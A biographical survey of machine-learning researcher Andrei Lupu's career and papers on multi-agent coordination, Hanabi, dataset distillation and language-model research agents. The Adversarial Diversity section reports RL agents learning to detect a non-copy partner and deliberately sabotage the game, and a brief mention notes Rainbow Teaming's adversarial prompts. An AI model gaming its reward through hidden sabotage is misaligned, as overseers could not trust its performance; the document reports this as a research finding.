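# Andrei Lupu: career and research from McGill and Meta AI to Oxford's FLAIR lab

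## Career from McGill to Oxford and the sources for it

Andrei Lupu is a machine-learning researcher who studies how artificial agents learn from, cooperate with and reason about one another. He studied at McGill University in Montreal under Doina Precup, worked at Facebook AI Research (FAIR, now Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory), and began a doctorate at Oxford with Jakob Foerster. Foerster's group, the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR), is in the Department of Engineering Science. Lupu's papers cover small mathematical models of imitation, cooperative card games and, more recently, large language models.

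Most of them use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Lupu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour Distillation*, a paper on compressing what an agent needs to learn into a handful of examples, give the standard formal version. At each step $t$ the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward $r_t$. The rule by which it picks is its policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside it. Training looks for the $\theta$ that gives the sum

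$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

the highest expected value. The sum is the total reward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that normally makes later rewards count for less.

A second agent complicates this. Suppose two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road, and each must keep left or keep right. Both earn 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they crash. In self-play, two copies of one driver train together until they settle on a side, and from then on they score 1 at every meeting. A second pair, training from a different random starting point, may settle on the other side and score just as well. Cross-play matches one driver from each pair. If each pair picked its side by chance, half of these meetings end in a crash, even though every driver scored perfectly with its own partner.

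Hengyuan Hu, one of Lupu's regular co-authors, describes the same failure in richer cooperative games: policies from the same algorithm can be completely incompatible because of details as small as the random seed. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they cooperate well when they first meet. The drivers cannot solve it if left and right are exactly alike. If both cars have the steering wheel on the left, keeping right gives a slightly better view, and a good training method should send both drivers to the right without prior agreement. According to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* page, Foerster developed this problem setting while a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in California.

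### McGill and Mila

Lupu's public record begins with a student prize, which McGill University reported on October 27, 2017, in *Andrei Lupu wins 1st prize in the Mathematical & Computational Sciences category*. He won it at the science faculty's Undergraduate Research Conference for a project, supervised by Precup, on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The project became a two-page paper at the AAAI conference in 2018, one of the two earliest entries in *Andrei Lupu*, his listing in the computer science bibliography dblp.

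The only source for the dates of the posts around it is The Org's *Andrei Lupu*, an aggregated career profile. It lists a research assistantship at McGill from May 2017 to September 2018, then a period as an undergraduate researcher at Mila until May 2020. Mila is a Montreal research institute, a partnership between McGill and the Université de Montréal. The 2017 prize is consistent with the McGill post, and Mila's *Andrei Lupu* page lists him among its alumni but gives no dates.

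According to Gairdner's *Doina Precup* profile, Precup divides her time between Google DeepMind, whose Montreal research team she co-founded, and McGill and Mila, where she co-directs the Reasoning and Learning Lab. Her interests include reinforcement learning and decisions under uncertainty, which are roughly the topics of Lupu's first papers.

His McGill degrees are less certain. The Org lists an honours BSc in computer science in 2020 and no master's degree. The *Doina Precup* page from McGill University's reinforcement learning lab lists him among her past students as "MSc, 2021, PhD student at University of Oxford". These entries don't necessarily conflict, since a student could finish a master's the year after a bachelor's, though that would be quick, and an aggregated profile can easily miss a degree.

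A 2022 fellowship casts further doubt on the finishing date given on the lab's page. McGill Reporter's *Two McGill students earn Borealis AI Fellowships* (2022) describes Lupu as a master's student doing research at McGill and Mila. The article is undated, but its photograph was filed in June 2022, about a year after the lab's date. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, also names him as a 2022 fellow.

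Lupu's master's studies are well documented, but the year he finished is uncertain. The lab's page also includes a student who left in 2023, so someone edited the list at least two years after the date it gives for Lupu and could have got his year wrong. Or the *Reporter* may have based its description on an earlier application of his. A McGill thesis would probably settle the matter. None has turned up, though there may be one in the university's repository.

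The fellowship went to ten students across Canada, and Lupu's topic was "collaborative multi-agent reinforcement learning and human-AI coordination". The *Reporter* mentions only Precup as a supervisor, but RBC Borealis lists both Precup and Foerster as faculty alongside Lupu, so he already had a connection to Oxford while he was still counted as a McGill student.

### Facebook AI Research, Oxford and Meta

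That connection came through Facebook. In 2021 Lupu published a paper with Brandon Cui, Hu and Foerster on TrajeDi, a training objective that rewards a group of policies for behaving differently from one another. The paper lists his affiliations as McGill and Mila and notes that he did the work while at Facebook AI Research. The Org has a matching but undated entry for a research intern and visiting researcher working "alongside Jakob Foerster and the Hanabi team". Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and it became a standard test for agents that must coordinate.

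The Org lists Lupu as a PhD student at Meta "from November 2022 to September 2020", which is impossible. Swapping the dates would plausibly place him at FAIR from just before the TrajeDi paper, but it would also make him a doctoral student two years before the *McGill Reporter* described him as finishing a master's. Taking November 2022 as the start of a joint post with Oxford fits the other evidence better, but the end date would still be wrong, so the entry is at best a lead.

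Affiliations on papers are firmer evidence, since the researchers supply them. *Behaviour Distillation* (ICLR 2024) lists Lupu at both Oxford and Meta AI, with a Meta email address, and lists the other two Oxford authors, Foerster and Chris Lu, only at Oxford. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025), which presents a test of language models based on a word game, lists Lupu, Willi and Foerster at both FAIR at Meta and Oxford. So by August 2025, Foerster, Lupu's supervisor, had the same two affiliations as Lupu. The code for the 2024 paper is in FLAIR's public repository, and the code for Decrypto is in Facebook Research's.

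Both papers acknowledge partial funding from a Quebec doctoral training scholarship, which the Decrypto paper attributes to the FRQNT, the branch of Quebec's research fund for natural sciences and technology. Lupu's doctorate has therefore drawn on public money from Quebec while he was affiliated with Oxford and an American company. Neither paper specifies what each funder paid for.

Lupu began his doctorate no earlier than mid-2022, if the *McGill Reporter* had his status right, and the ICLR paper shows him at Oxford by 2024. A November 2022 start would fit these dates, but they don't confirm it. The affiliations on his 2022 and 2023 papers might narrow the range.

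The Org gives 2026 as Lupu's expected graduation year, but no Oxford thesis has turned up, and where he works as of December 2026 is unconfirmed. The latest item in dblp's list, last updated on February 13, 2026, is *DéjàQ*, a January paper on evolving problems for training, with Foerster again a co-author.

In September 2026 the University of Oxford reported the launch of the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which combines FLAIR with four other research groups and has Foerster as its founding director. The announcement does not mention Lupu, but that is not evidence that he has left or taken a new post.

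None of these university, fellowship or profile pages carries a statement by Lupu himself on AI risk or safety.

### Co-authors and citations

The dblp bibliography shows the change of supervisor more clearly than any of the profiles. It lists 24 titles under Lupu's name, counting a conference paper and its preprint once. All five from 2018 to 2020 are with Precup. Of the 19 since 2021, 18 are with Foerster and none is with Precup, although she was still his supervisor of record for the 2022 fellowship. The count is slightly incomplete, since Mila's page lists one paper that dblp lacks, a theoretical study of exploration in reinforcement learning. If The Org has the right year for his bachelor's degree, Lupu had published all five earlier titles by the year he graduated.

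Hu and Cui belong to the Hanabi years. Each shares the same four papers with him:

- *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), the TrajeDi paper
- *Off-Team Learning* (2022)
- *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022)
- *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023)

Lupu's collaborators at Oxford overlap with this group mainly through Foerster. Chris Lu co-authored *Behaviour Distillation* and a related 2024 paper, *Discovering Minimal Reinforcement Learning Environments*, as well as *JaxMARL*, a collection of environments and algorithms for training several agents at once. Timon Willi also worked on *JaxMARL* and later on Decrypto.

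Minqi Jiang shares seven titles with Lupu, more than any of these four. The first three are *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), *JaxMARL* and *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which generates varied adversarial prompts. Yoram Bachrach also co-wrote the other four, all from 2025: a paper on combining code-writing language models with self-play, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* and *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*. The last of these, by Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach alone, is the only title since 2021 that Foerster did not co-write.

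How much of a paper can be credited to Lupu depends partly on the size of the team. TrajeDi had four authors, while the speedrunning benchmark had 23 and the paper on research agents had 25, with his name in the middle of the two longer lists. He is first author on seven of the 24 titles, but on only three since 2021: TrajeDi, *Behaviour Distillation* and Decrypto. In machine learning the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, so those three are the best guide to what he has pursued on his own initiative, though they are also joint papers.

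His citation count needs even more caution. An aggregator's copy of his Google Scholar profile shows 9,969 citations and an h-index of 8, which means that no paper outside his eight most cited has more than eight citations. If the profile lists about as many papers as dblp does, the other sixteen have at most 128 citations between them. That leaves more than 9,800 for the top eight, an average of over 1,200 each.

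One enormously cited paper would explain the citation total better than eight very successful ones. The obvious candidate is Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 language models, which has a very long author list, and Lupu had an affiliation with Meta that year. But dblp does not list the report among his publications, and his authorship is unconfirmed. The total could also be an error by the aggregator. Either way, it is a poor measure of how much other researchers have used the papers he led.

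## Work at McGill and Facebook AI Research on learning with other agents

### Imitation and gifts

Lupu kept working on bandit problems after his 2017 prize project. Rewards in these problems are random, so a learner can find out an option's average reward only by trying it. Researchers score the learner by its regret, the expected reward it loses by not picking the best option every time.

In *Leveraging Observations in Bandits*, Lupu, Durand and Precup (2019) let a learner supplement its own experience by watching another agent, the target, choose among the same options. The learner sees the target's choices but not its rewards. The target isn't trying to teach and may be bad at the task, so copying it is risky, but its choices may still be informative.

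They started from the Upper Confidence Bound rule (UCB), which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average payoff so far and picks the option with the highest sum. If the learner has tried option $a$ a total of $N_a$ times by turn $t$, for an average payoff of $m_a$, the sum is

$$m_a + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. A short earlier version of the work, Lupu, Durand and Precup's *Leveraging Observational Learning for Exploration in Bandits* (2018), multiplies the bonus by a factor that depends on $\tilde N_a$, the number of times the target has picked the same option:

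$$m_a + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln t}{N_a}} \cdot \sqrt{\max\left(1 - \frac{N_a}{\tilde N_a},\, 0\right)}$$

If the target has picked an option 100 times and the learner only 10, the factor is about 0.95, and the learner explores the option almost as readily as under plain UCB. Once the learner has picked it as often as the target has, the bonus is zero and the learner judges the option only by its average reward.

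A good target avoids bad options, so the learner stops choosing them sooner. With two options whose average payoffs differ by $\Delta$, and with $C=2$, the main term of the regret bound after $T$ turns can fall to $4 \ln T/\Delta$, half the usual value for UCB.

A poor target does limited harm. Suppose it picks the worse option 99% of the time. The factor for that option approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so the learner's exploration bonus is at most that of plain UCB, which tries a worse option only about $\ln T$ times. The bigger danger is that the learner abandons the better option after a few unlucky tries because the target rarely picks it and the bonus has vanished. But a target that picks the better option 1% of the time has picked it about $t/100$ times by turn $t$, which eventually outgrows any multiple of $\ln t$. The learner needs only about $\ln t/\Delta^2$ tries to tell the two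 options apart, so it can always eventually explore the better option enough.

The argument fails only for a target that practically never picks the best option. For any other target, regret stays of order $\ln T$, though the constant factor grows without limit as the target gets worse. Lupu and colleagues concede that a bad target can make the learner perform worse than plain UCB.

In their 2018 simulations, the learner still made progress with a target that was right one time in a thousand, whereas a follower that copied the target's most frequent choice did not. The theorem doesn't account for this result because its condition could not have been met. With the payoffs they used, the target would have had to pick the better option about 23,000 times in the 15,000 turns plotted. The 2019 experiments came closer to the theory because they used targets that very probably met its assumptions.

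Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, went further and let agents change one another's rewards. They used Harvest, an existing simulation of a shared resource, in which ten agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a second beam, which splits a gift of 1 among all other agents in range, and compared three rules for paying for it:

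- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses 1 for every gift.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- **Replenishable budget:** each agent earns 1 to give away for every two apples it collects.

Without gifts, the agents learned to harvest greedily and stripped the patches, and their returns collapsed between roughly the 1,500th and 3,500th training episodes. Returns recovered once the agents learned to shoot each other, which cut the number of active harvesters to what the apples could support. The same collapse happened under both budget rules. Under the zero-sum rule, returns only dipped, and the agents reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than agents under the other conditions.

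Most of this effect probably came from better aim rather than generosity. Agents act largely at random early in training, so they make gifts by accident, and under the zero-sum rule an accidental gift reduces their own reward whenever someone is in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to shoot whoever stood in front of them to avoid that loss. The two beams have the same range, so these agents were already good shots when apples ran short. For most of the period in which the others collapsed, they fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts but kept more rivals out of play.

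When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams in the trained agents, those taken from the middle of zero-sum training still harvested more sustainably than the others. This restraint didn't last, and by the end of training the agents had almost stopped giving gifts under every rule, since an agent does better by accepting gifts and making none. The agents also couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't single out freeloaders.

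The evidence comes from one environment and four sets of training parameters. A follow-up, *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), credits Lupu and Precup with introducing gifting and uses it during training to steer self-interested agents towards cooperative outcomes.

### Trajectory diversity

At Facebook AI Research, Lupu turned to games in which all players share one reward. Greed is not a problem in these games, but agents trained separately can still fail together because their habits don't match. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a three-page abstract that preceded the full TrajeDi paper, Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) trace this failure to self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself. The two determine which situations they encounter, so if neither ever makes a certain move, neither learns how to respond when a new partner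 makes it.

Their remedy is to train a population of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ in self-play, together with one extra policy, BR, that has to be a good response to all of them. BR is the agent that will meet strangers. Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(J(BR,\pi_i) + J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big) + J(BR,BR) + \alpha\, \mathrm{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\right]$$

where $J(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected total reward when $\pi$ plays with $\mu$. The $J$ terms cover BR's play with each member of the population, each member's play with itself, and BR's play with its own copy. The final term is a bonus for a varied population, and $\alpha$ sets its size.

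That bonus builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far a set of probability distributions lie from their average. Here they are distributions over trajectories, a trajectory $\tau$ being the full record of states and actions in one game:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\tau} P(\tau|\pi_i)\,\log\frac{P(\tau|\pi_i)}{\bar P(\tau)}$$

$\bar P$ is the average of the $n$ distributions. The divergence is 0 if all the policies behave identically, and it reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if no two of them could produce the same game. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so they cancel in the fraction, and the logarithm depends only on the policies' action probabilities, which the trainer knows.

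In a long game this measure is too easy to satisfy. Take two policies without any randomness that differ in a single action out of 100. They never produce the same game, so they score $\log 2$, exactly as much as two policies with nothing in common. TrajeDi deals with this through a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, separate from the discount on rewards. For each step $t$, it replaces the probability of the whole action sequence with

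$$\delta_{i,t}(\tau) = \prod_{t'} \pi_i(a_{t'}|s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}$$

The bonus then compares each policy's $\delta$ with the population's average $\delta$, and averages the result over all steps. With $\gamma = 1$, every exponent is 1 and the result is the ordinary divergence. With $\gamma = 0$, only the action at step $t$ counts, so the two nearly identical policies differ at one step in 100 and score about $(\log 2)/100$. With $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, nearby actions count more than distant ones. At $\gamma = 0.5$, an action one step away has an exponent of 0.5, and one two steps away has 0.25.

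Lupu, Hu and Foerster tried the method on a one-move game. One player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the square where they cross. Rows 1 and 2 both have a 1 in column 1. Rows 3 to 10 each have a 1 in the column with the same number as the row. The squares just off that diagonal contain 0.02, and the rest contain 0. Agents trained by self-play can settle on any of the ten squares containing a 1 and score perfectly.

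Consider a population of two. The loss then contains five $J$ terms, each worth at most 1.

| Where the two policies settle | Best total of the five $J$ terms | Diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same winning square | 5 | 0 |
| On two different diagonal squares | about 4 | $\alpha \log 2$ |
| On rows 1 and 2, both with column 1 | 5 | $\alpha \log 2$ |

On the diagonal, BR loses a point if the population varies, because no single column suits two different rows. Column 1 suits both row 1 and row 2, so the population can vary between those rows while BR still gets a perfect score with every member. That solution has the lowest loss for any positive $\alpha$. Without the bonus, it ties with the same-square solutions, so training does not favor it.

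The experiment supports this. Lupu and colleagues trained 50 populations of two with the bonus, 50 without it, and 50 individual agents. All three groups reached the top score in self-play. In cross-play, the BR policies from the TrajeDi populations did just as well as in self-play, while the other two groups did only slightly better than chance. A population without the bonus did no better than a single agent, presumably because its members converged on the same solution. However, Lupu and colleagues designed the game to have one solution of this kind, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real tasks have such a solution.

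### Hanabi and Other-Play

Hanabi is a harder test, and Foerster's group already had a method for it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to train agents using symmetries of the game that are known in advance. For instance, Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself that has the colours relabelled. A private convention such as "a red hint means play your newest card" fails in training because the partner may see blue where the agent sees red, so the agent keeps only conventions that work under any relabelling.

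Hu and colleagues had also tried training a population of agents in Hanabi and found that it didn't produce high cross-play scores. With Other-Play, two conventions can both respect the symmetries and still be incompatible. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) identifies the method's failure to choose consistently between them as a weakness.

The full version of TrajeDi, by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), therefore added the diversity bonus to a pool of Other-Play agents. Their conference poster for *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives these scores out of 25:

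| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Other-Play agents | 24.24 | 23.65 |
| Best response to a pool of Other-Play agents | 24.17 | 23.66 |
| The same, with TrajeDi | 24.22 | 24.09 |

The ordinary pool added almost nothing, as in the matrix game. TrajeDi raised cross-play by 0.43 points over that pool and cut the gap between self-play and cross-play from about 0.5 to 0.13. The gain is small on a 25-point scale because Other-Play had already produced most of the improvement in cross-play. These scores therefore don't show how TrajeDi would perform in Hanabi if training didn't use the game's known symmetries.

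These results are also hard to compare with other Hanabi results. Lucas and Allen (2022) write in *Any-Play* that TrajeDi was so computationally demanding that Lupu and his colleagues had to change the rules of the game. They give Other-Play's best cross-play score in two-player Hanabi as 21.7, about two points below the 23.65 on the poster. The altered rules may partly explain the gap. The comparison within the table is still fair if all three methods played the same version.

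### Objections to trajectory diversity

*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) uses TrajeDi as a comparison method in a simulated household-robot task, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) does the same in Hanabi. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds on it by training a separate TrajeDi population for each of several reward schemes and having the resulting best responses vote on every action.

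Lucas and Allen mainly object to how Hu and Lupu measured cross-play, which was by pairing agents from separate runs of the same algorithm. A stranger in the real world won't usually have trained that way. Lucas and Allen propose also testing agents with partners trained by other algorithms. In their Hanabi experiments, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning, a later method from the same group, did worse on this test. An earlier Hanabi competition had shown a similar gap, with a winning score of 20.6 for agents playing with copies of themselves and 13.2 for mixed teams.

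They left TrajeDi out, citing the timing of its publication and the changed rules. Their results therefore aren't evidence of whether it works with agents trained by other algorithms, and neither is the 24.09. This matters because Lupu and colleagues motivate the work with rescue robots and self-driving cars. Strictly defined, zero-shot coordination assumes that partners follow an agreed training method, but the human partners of these machines won't have followed one.

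It is also unclear how much the choice of diversity formula matters. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced MAZE in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution*. The method evolves separate populations of agents and partners for tasks where the two have different abilities. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. MAZE normally measures diversity one state at a time, and performance barely changed when they used TrajeDi's trajectory measure instead. On one kitchen layout, with a partner model trained on human play, TrajeDi scored 50, MAZE with trajectory diversity 101, and ordinary MAZE 112.

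So most of the improvement came from the rest of the training scheme. Xue and colleagues conclude only that the choice of diversity term had minimal effect in this setting, not that diversity is useless. In their ablations, the term did nothing on its own but helped once agents also changed partners during training. They also used their own version of TrajeDi as a baseline, based on the official demo, and Overcooked lacks Hanabi's hidden cards. Trajectory measures might matter more where the history of play carries information.

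*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) drops trajectory statistics altogether. Two cooks who only carry onions can take different routes around a kitchen, and a trajectory measure counts them as diverse even though a partner would treat them the same way. TrajeDi's discount stops one odd action from counting as a whole new style, but it doesn't fix this problem because two routes can differ at nearly every step.

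PopGen uses a language model to describe distinct ways to play and to turn each description into a program that plays that way. A second model checks the resulting play against the description. Agents trained with these programs as partners earned the highest average reward in all four test environments. In Overcooked, their average score with their worst partner was 31.2, against 11.2 for the best competing method, but the standard deviation across five runs was 44.6, so that lead is uncertain. The comparison did not include TrajeDi. The test partners were scripts written to have recognisably different strategies, which probably favours PopGen because it generates training partners of the same kind.

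### Adversarial Diversity and related Hanabi work

Lupu had helped make much the same criticism three years before PopGen. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), Cui, Lupu and colleagues cite the TrajeDi paper when describing policies that differ slightly in their action probabilities but share one overall strategy. They compare the problem to a walking robot that maximises diversity by wiggling a finger at different moments instead of learning new ways to walk.

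They define difference through incompatibility instead. Given an existing agent, which they call the repulser, they train a new one whose conventions don't work with it. Simply rewarding the new agent for scoring well with its own copy and badly with the repulser teaches it to sabotage the game, and learning to cooperate with a saboteur isn't useful. The agent learns to recognise when its partner isn't a copy of itself, and then deliberately plays unplayable cards.

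Their solution relies on Off-Belief Learning, which stops agents from inventing private codes. Suppose an agent happens to hint red whenever its partner holds a playable card. The partner plays the card, both score, and training reinforces the habit, although red has nothing to do with being playable. Off-Belief Learning prevents this by drawing new hidden cards after each action, as if all earlier moves had been random, and rewarding the agent for what would have happened with those cards. A hint then earns reward only through the information it openly reveals. Repeating the process with the newly trained policy in place of the random one produces stronger players.

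Adversarial Diversity changes some of these imagined steps. With a set probability, the algorithm draws the hidden cards as if the repulser had made all the earlier moves, lets the repulser respond, and reverses the sign of the reward. Otherwise the agent plays with itself as usual. The switch can happen at any step and isn't visible in the real game, so the agent can't tell which partner it has and play badly only with the repulser.

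In tests with four repulsers, agents trained with either the simple method or the new one scored about 24 when playing with copies of themselves. When paired with their repulsers, agents from the simple method played 1.1 to 2.4 cards per game that their information showed to be unplayable, compared with at most 0.1 for agents from the new method. The new agents still coordinated poorly with their repulsers, with average scores between 1.9 and 9.1. For example, one repulser favoured hints about a card's number, while the agents trained against it used colour hints to mark playable cards.

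Separate runs didn't always lead to the same new conventions. Agents trained independently against the number-hinting repulser scored 24.09 together, but those trained against an Off-Belief Learning agent averaged only 8.33, which weakens the paper's claim that the method is reproducible. The method also takes a lot of computation and requires turn-based games where everyone sees each action. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) adds that it wouldn't work in games without hidden information, since there would be no hidden cards to redraw.

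TrajeDi uses a varied population to train one robust agent, whereas Cui and colleagues mainly wanted skilled and varied partners for testing other people's agents. This partly addresses a limitation of Lucas and Allen's test, which is only as good as the partners in it.

Off-Belief Learning depends on a model that predicts the hidden cards, and its predictions are less accurate in situations that were rare in training. *Off-Team Learning* (2022) gives more weight to situations that other policies would produce, to improve both the predictions and the agent's play with an unfamiliar partner.

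*Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022) studies moves so unusual that a partner should notice and work out what is going on. Its algorithm was the first to produce Hanabi's "finesse", a hint that makes sense only if another player already holds the missing card.

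## Doctoral and Meta work on generated training data and research agents

The agents in the Hanabi papers learn by playing a very large number of games. In *Behaviour Distillation*, the first paper Lupu led after TrajeDi, he worked on replacing that kind of training with a few artificial examples.

### Behaviour Distillation

This work starts from dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples. A model trained on those examples should do about as well as one trained on the original data. For handwritten digits, for example, ten synthetic images, one per digit, can train a classifier to about 94% accuracy.

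Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to compress, since agents collect data as they learn and their policies affect what they collect. Lupu and colleagues avoid training an expert first and compressing a record of its behaviour, because the expert may be too erratic to compress well and because small copying errors build up. A copy that makes one wrong move soon reaches situations the expert never met, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, its loss over $T$ steps can grow like $\epsilon T^2$.

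So they leave out the expert and judge a dataset only by the agent it produces:

$$\max_{D}\; J(\theta^*(D)) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(D) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, D)$$

$D$ is a small set of states, each paired with the action to take in it. $L$ measures how badly a policy imitates those pairs, $\theta^*(D)$ is the policy that imitates them best, and $J$ is the total reward that policy earns in the real environment. The states needn't be ones an agent would ever encounter.

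Their search method, HaDES (Hallucinating Datasets with Evolution Strategies), repeats four steps:

1. Make 2,048 variants of the current dataset by adding random noise to it.
2. Train a new policy on each variant by plain imitation.
3. Run each policy in the environment and record its total reward $J_i$.
4. Move the dataset towards the noise that went with high rewards.

The last step is the update

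$$D \leftarrow D + \frac{\alpha}{P\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{P} J_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $P$ is the number of variants, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in variant $i$ before scaling by $\sigma$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. Suppose one number in the dataset is the tilt of a pole. If variants with a larger tilt earn more on average, the tilt goes up. Nobody has to calculate how a change in the data would affect the policy's training, which would mean tracing derivatives back through hundreds of updates.

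Lupu and colleagues tested HaDES on eight control tasks in the physics simulator Brax, most of them involving simulated walking bodies, with 64 pairs per dataset. They also used 16 pairs for each of four simplified Atari games. Four pairs can train a one-legged hopping robot, and two are enough to balance a pole on a cart. Those two pairs are easy to interpret, since one has the cart move left when the pole leans left and the other covers the opposite case.

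PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, still did better than HaDES overall after 50 million steps of training. The paper plots these results without listing scores. HaDES narrowed the gap between PPO and direct evolution, which adjusts a network's weights, also by trying random variants. HaDES matched or beat direct evolution on all eight Brax tasks, beat it on one of the Atari-style games and matched it on two.

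These results come from a version of HaDES that starts every policy from the same untrained network, so the dataset can exploit quirks of that network. A second version draws new random starting networks in every round. It earned less reward, but its datasets worked much better for networks of other sizes and with other training settings. The transfer results include only the better half of the policies for each network size, so a user who picked settings without testing them should expect worse results.

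HaDES's high score on a task where a humanoid must stand up came from a glitch in the simulator's collision physics that launched the body into the air. Lupu and colleagues also merged the datasets for two tasks and trained a single agent on both. The agent kept about half of the single-task performance on one pair of tasks and all of it on another, but the second pair included the standing task, so the glitch affects that result too.

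Performance suffered when the dataset was too small or too large. With only four pairs, a humanoid being trained to walk scored 1,013, about what it would earn by standing still. With 256 pairs, performance fell again, possibly because evolution works poorly with so many numbers to adjust. The method also set a record for distilling a dataset of clothing pictures to ten images, at 80.2% accuracy, but Lupu and colleagues ran into a similar problem and couldn't scale it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images.

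The main limitation is computation. The Brax experiments ran for 2,000 rounds and trained about four million policies to produce one dataset. If each policy plays one full episode of 1,000 steps, the search takes about four billion steps, some 80 times as many as PPO had. That is too much computation for training one agent, so distilling a dataset makes sense only if researchers reuse it. Further agents can learn from it in seconds without any practice.

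*Discovering Minimal Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liesen, Lu et al., 2024), with Lupu as third of six authors, describes a method for evolving whole artificial environments. The researchers found that episodes could shrink to a single step, in which the agent sees a state, acts and receives a reward. Agents learned several Brax tasks from 10,000 such steps instead of the usual millions, although producing the environment took far more computation than training an agent directly.

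### JaxMARL

Searches like these are practical only because graphics processors (GPUs) can train thousands of small policies at once. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) brought the same approach to games with several agents. Such games traditionally run on a computer's main processor while the learning happens on a GPU, so data must move back and forth between them. JaxMARL runs both the game and the learning on the GPU and plays many copies of a game in parallel.

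A single training run was about 14 times faster than with existing tools, and running many together made each up to 12,500 times faster. In one test, 1,024 complete training runs took 198 seconds, while an older library needed 70 minutes for one.

Almost all of the speedup comes from parallelism. A single game of Hanabi runs slower in JaxMARL than in the original, at 1,400 steps per second against 2,100, but 10,000 games run together reach five million. That suits research on cross-play, which needs many separately trained agents. The library includes Hanabi and Overcooked, and Rutherford and colleagues recommend using both as the minimum test for zero-shot coordination. They hoped faster experiments would lead to broader testing, since an earlier survey had found that half of 75 recent multi-agent papers used only one environment. A single PPO training run on Hanabi still took seven and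 a half hours.

The paper marks Lupu as one of nine core contributors among its 21 authors.

### Research agents at Meta

Lupu's work at Meta turned towards language models. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 paper by Mikayel Samvelyan, Lupu and ten others, looks for prompts that make language models fail, so that developers can make the models more robust. Two papers from 2025, both large team projects led by others, test whether language-model agents can do machine-learning research.

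*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a public contest to train a small version of the language model GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, an agent gets the program behind one record and has to match the next record. It may also get hints about what the human record-holder changed, given as pseudocode, a description or a short imitation of a research paper.

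The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers. If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches nine, it scores 50%. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best result was 46%, by OpenAI's o3-mini with all three hints and the best of five ways of organising the search. With the other four, the same model and hints scored between 24% and 39%.

DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. Zhao and colleagues also had the best agent build on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. The agent recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

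The other study uses MLE-bench, a set of 75 past contests from the machine-learning site Kaggle. An agent has 24 hours to build a model for each contest, and the benchmark checks whether the result would have earned a medal. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) raised the medal rate on a subset of 22 contests from 39.6% to 47.7%.

They describe an agent as a search policy that selects which earlier attempt to work on next and a set of operators that tell the language model how to draft, debug or improve a program. AIDE, the previous leading agent, uses a greedy search policy that always returns to the attempt with the best score. They also tried tree search and an evolutionary method, which spend some time on less promising attempts as well.

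With AIDE's operators, more elaborate search methods did no better than greedy search. New operators with the same greedy search raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, and tree search then brought it to about 47%, so most of the improvement came from the operators. Among other changes, the new operators prompt the model to start with simple solutions and show it only closely related attempts instead of a summary of everything it has tried.

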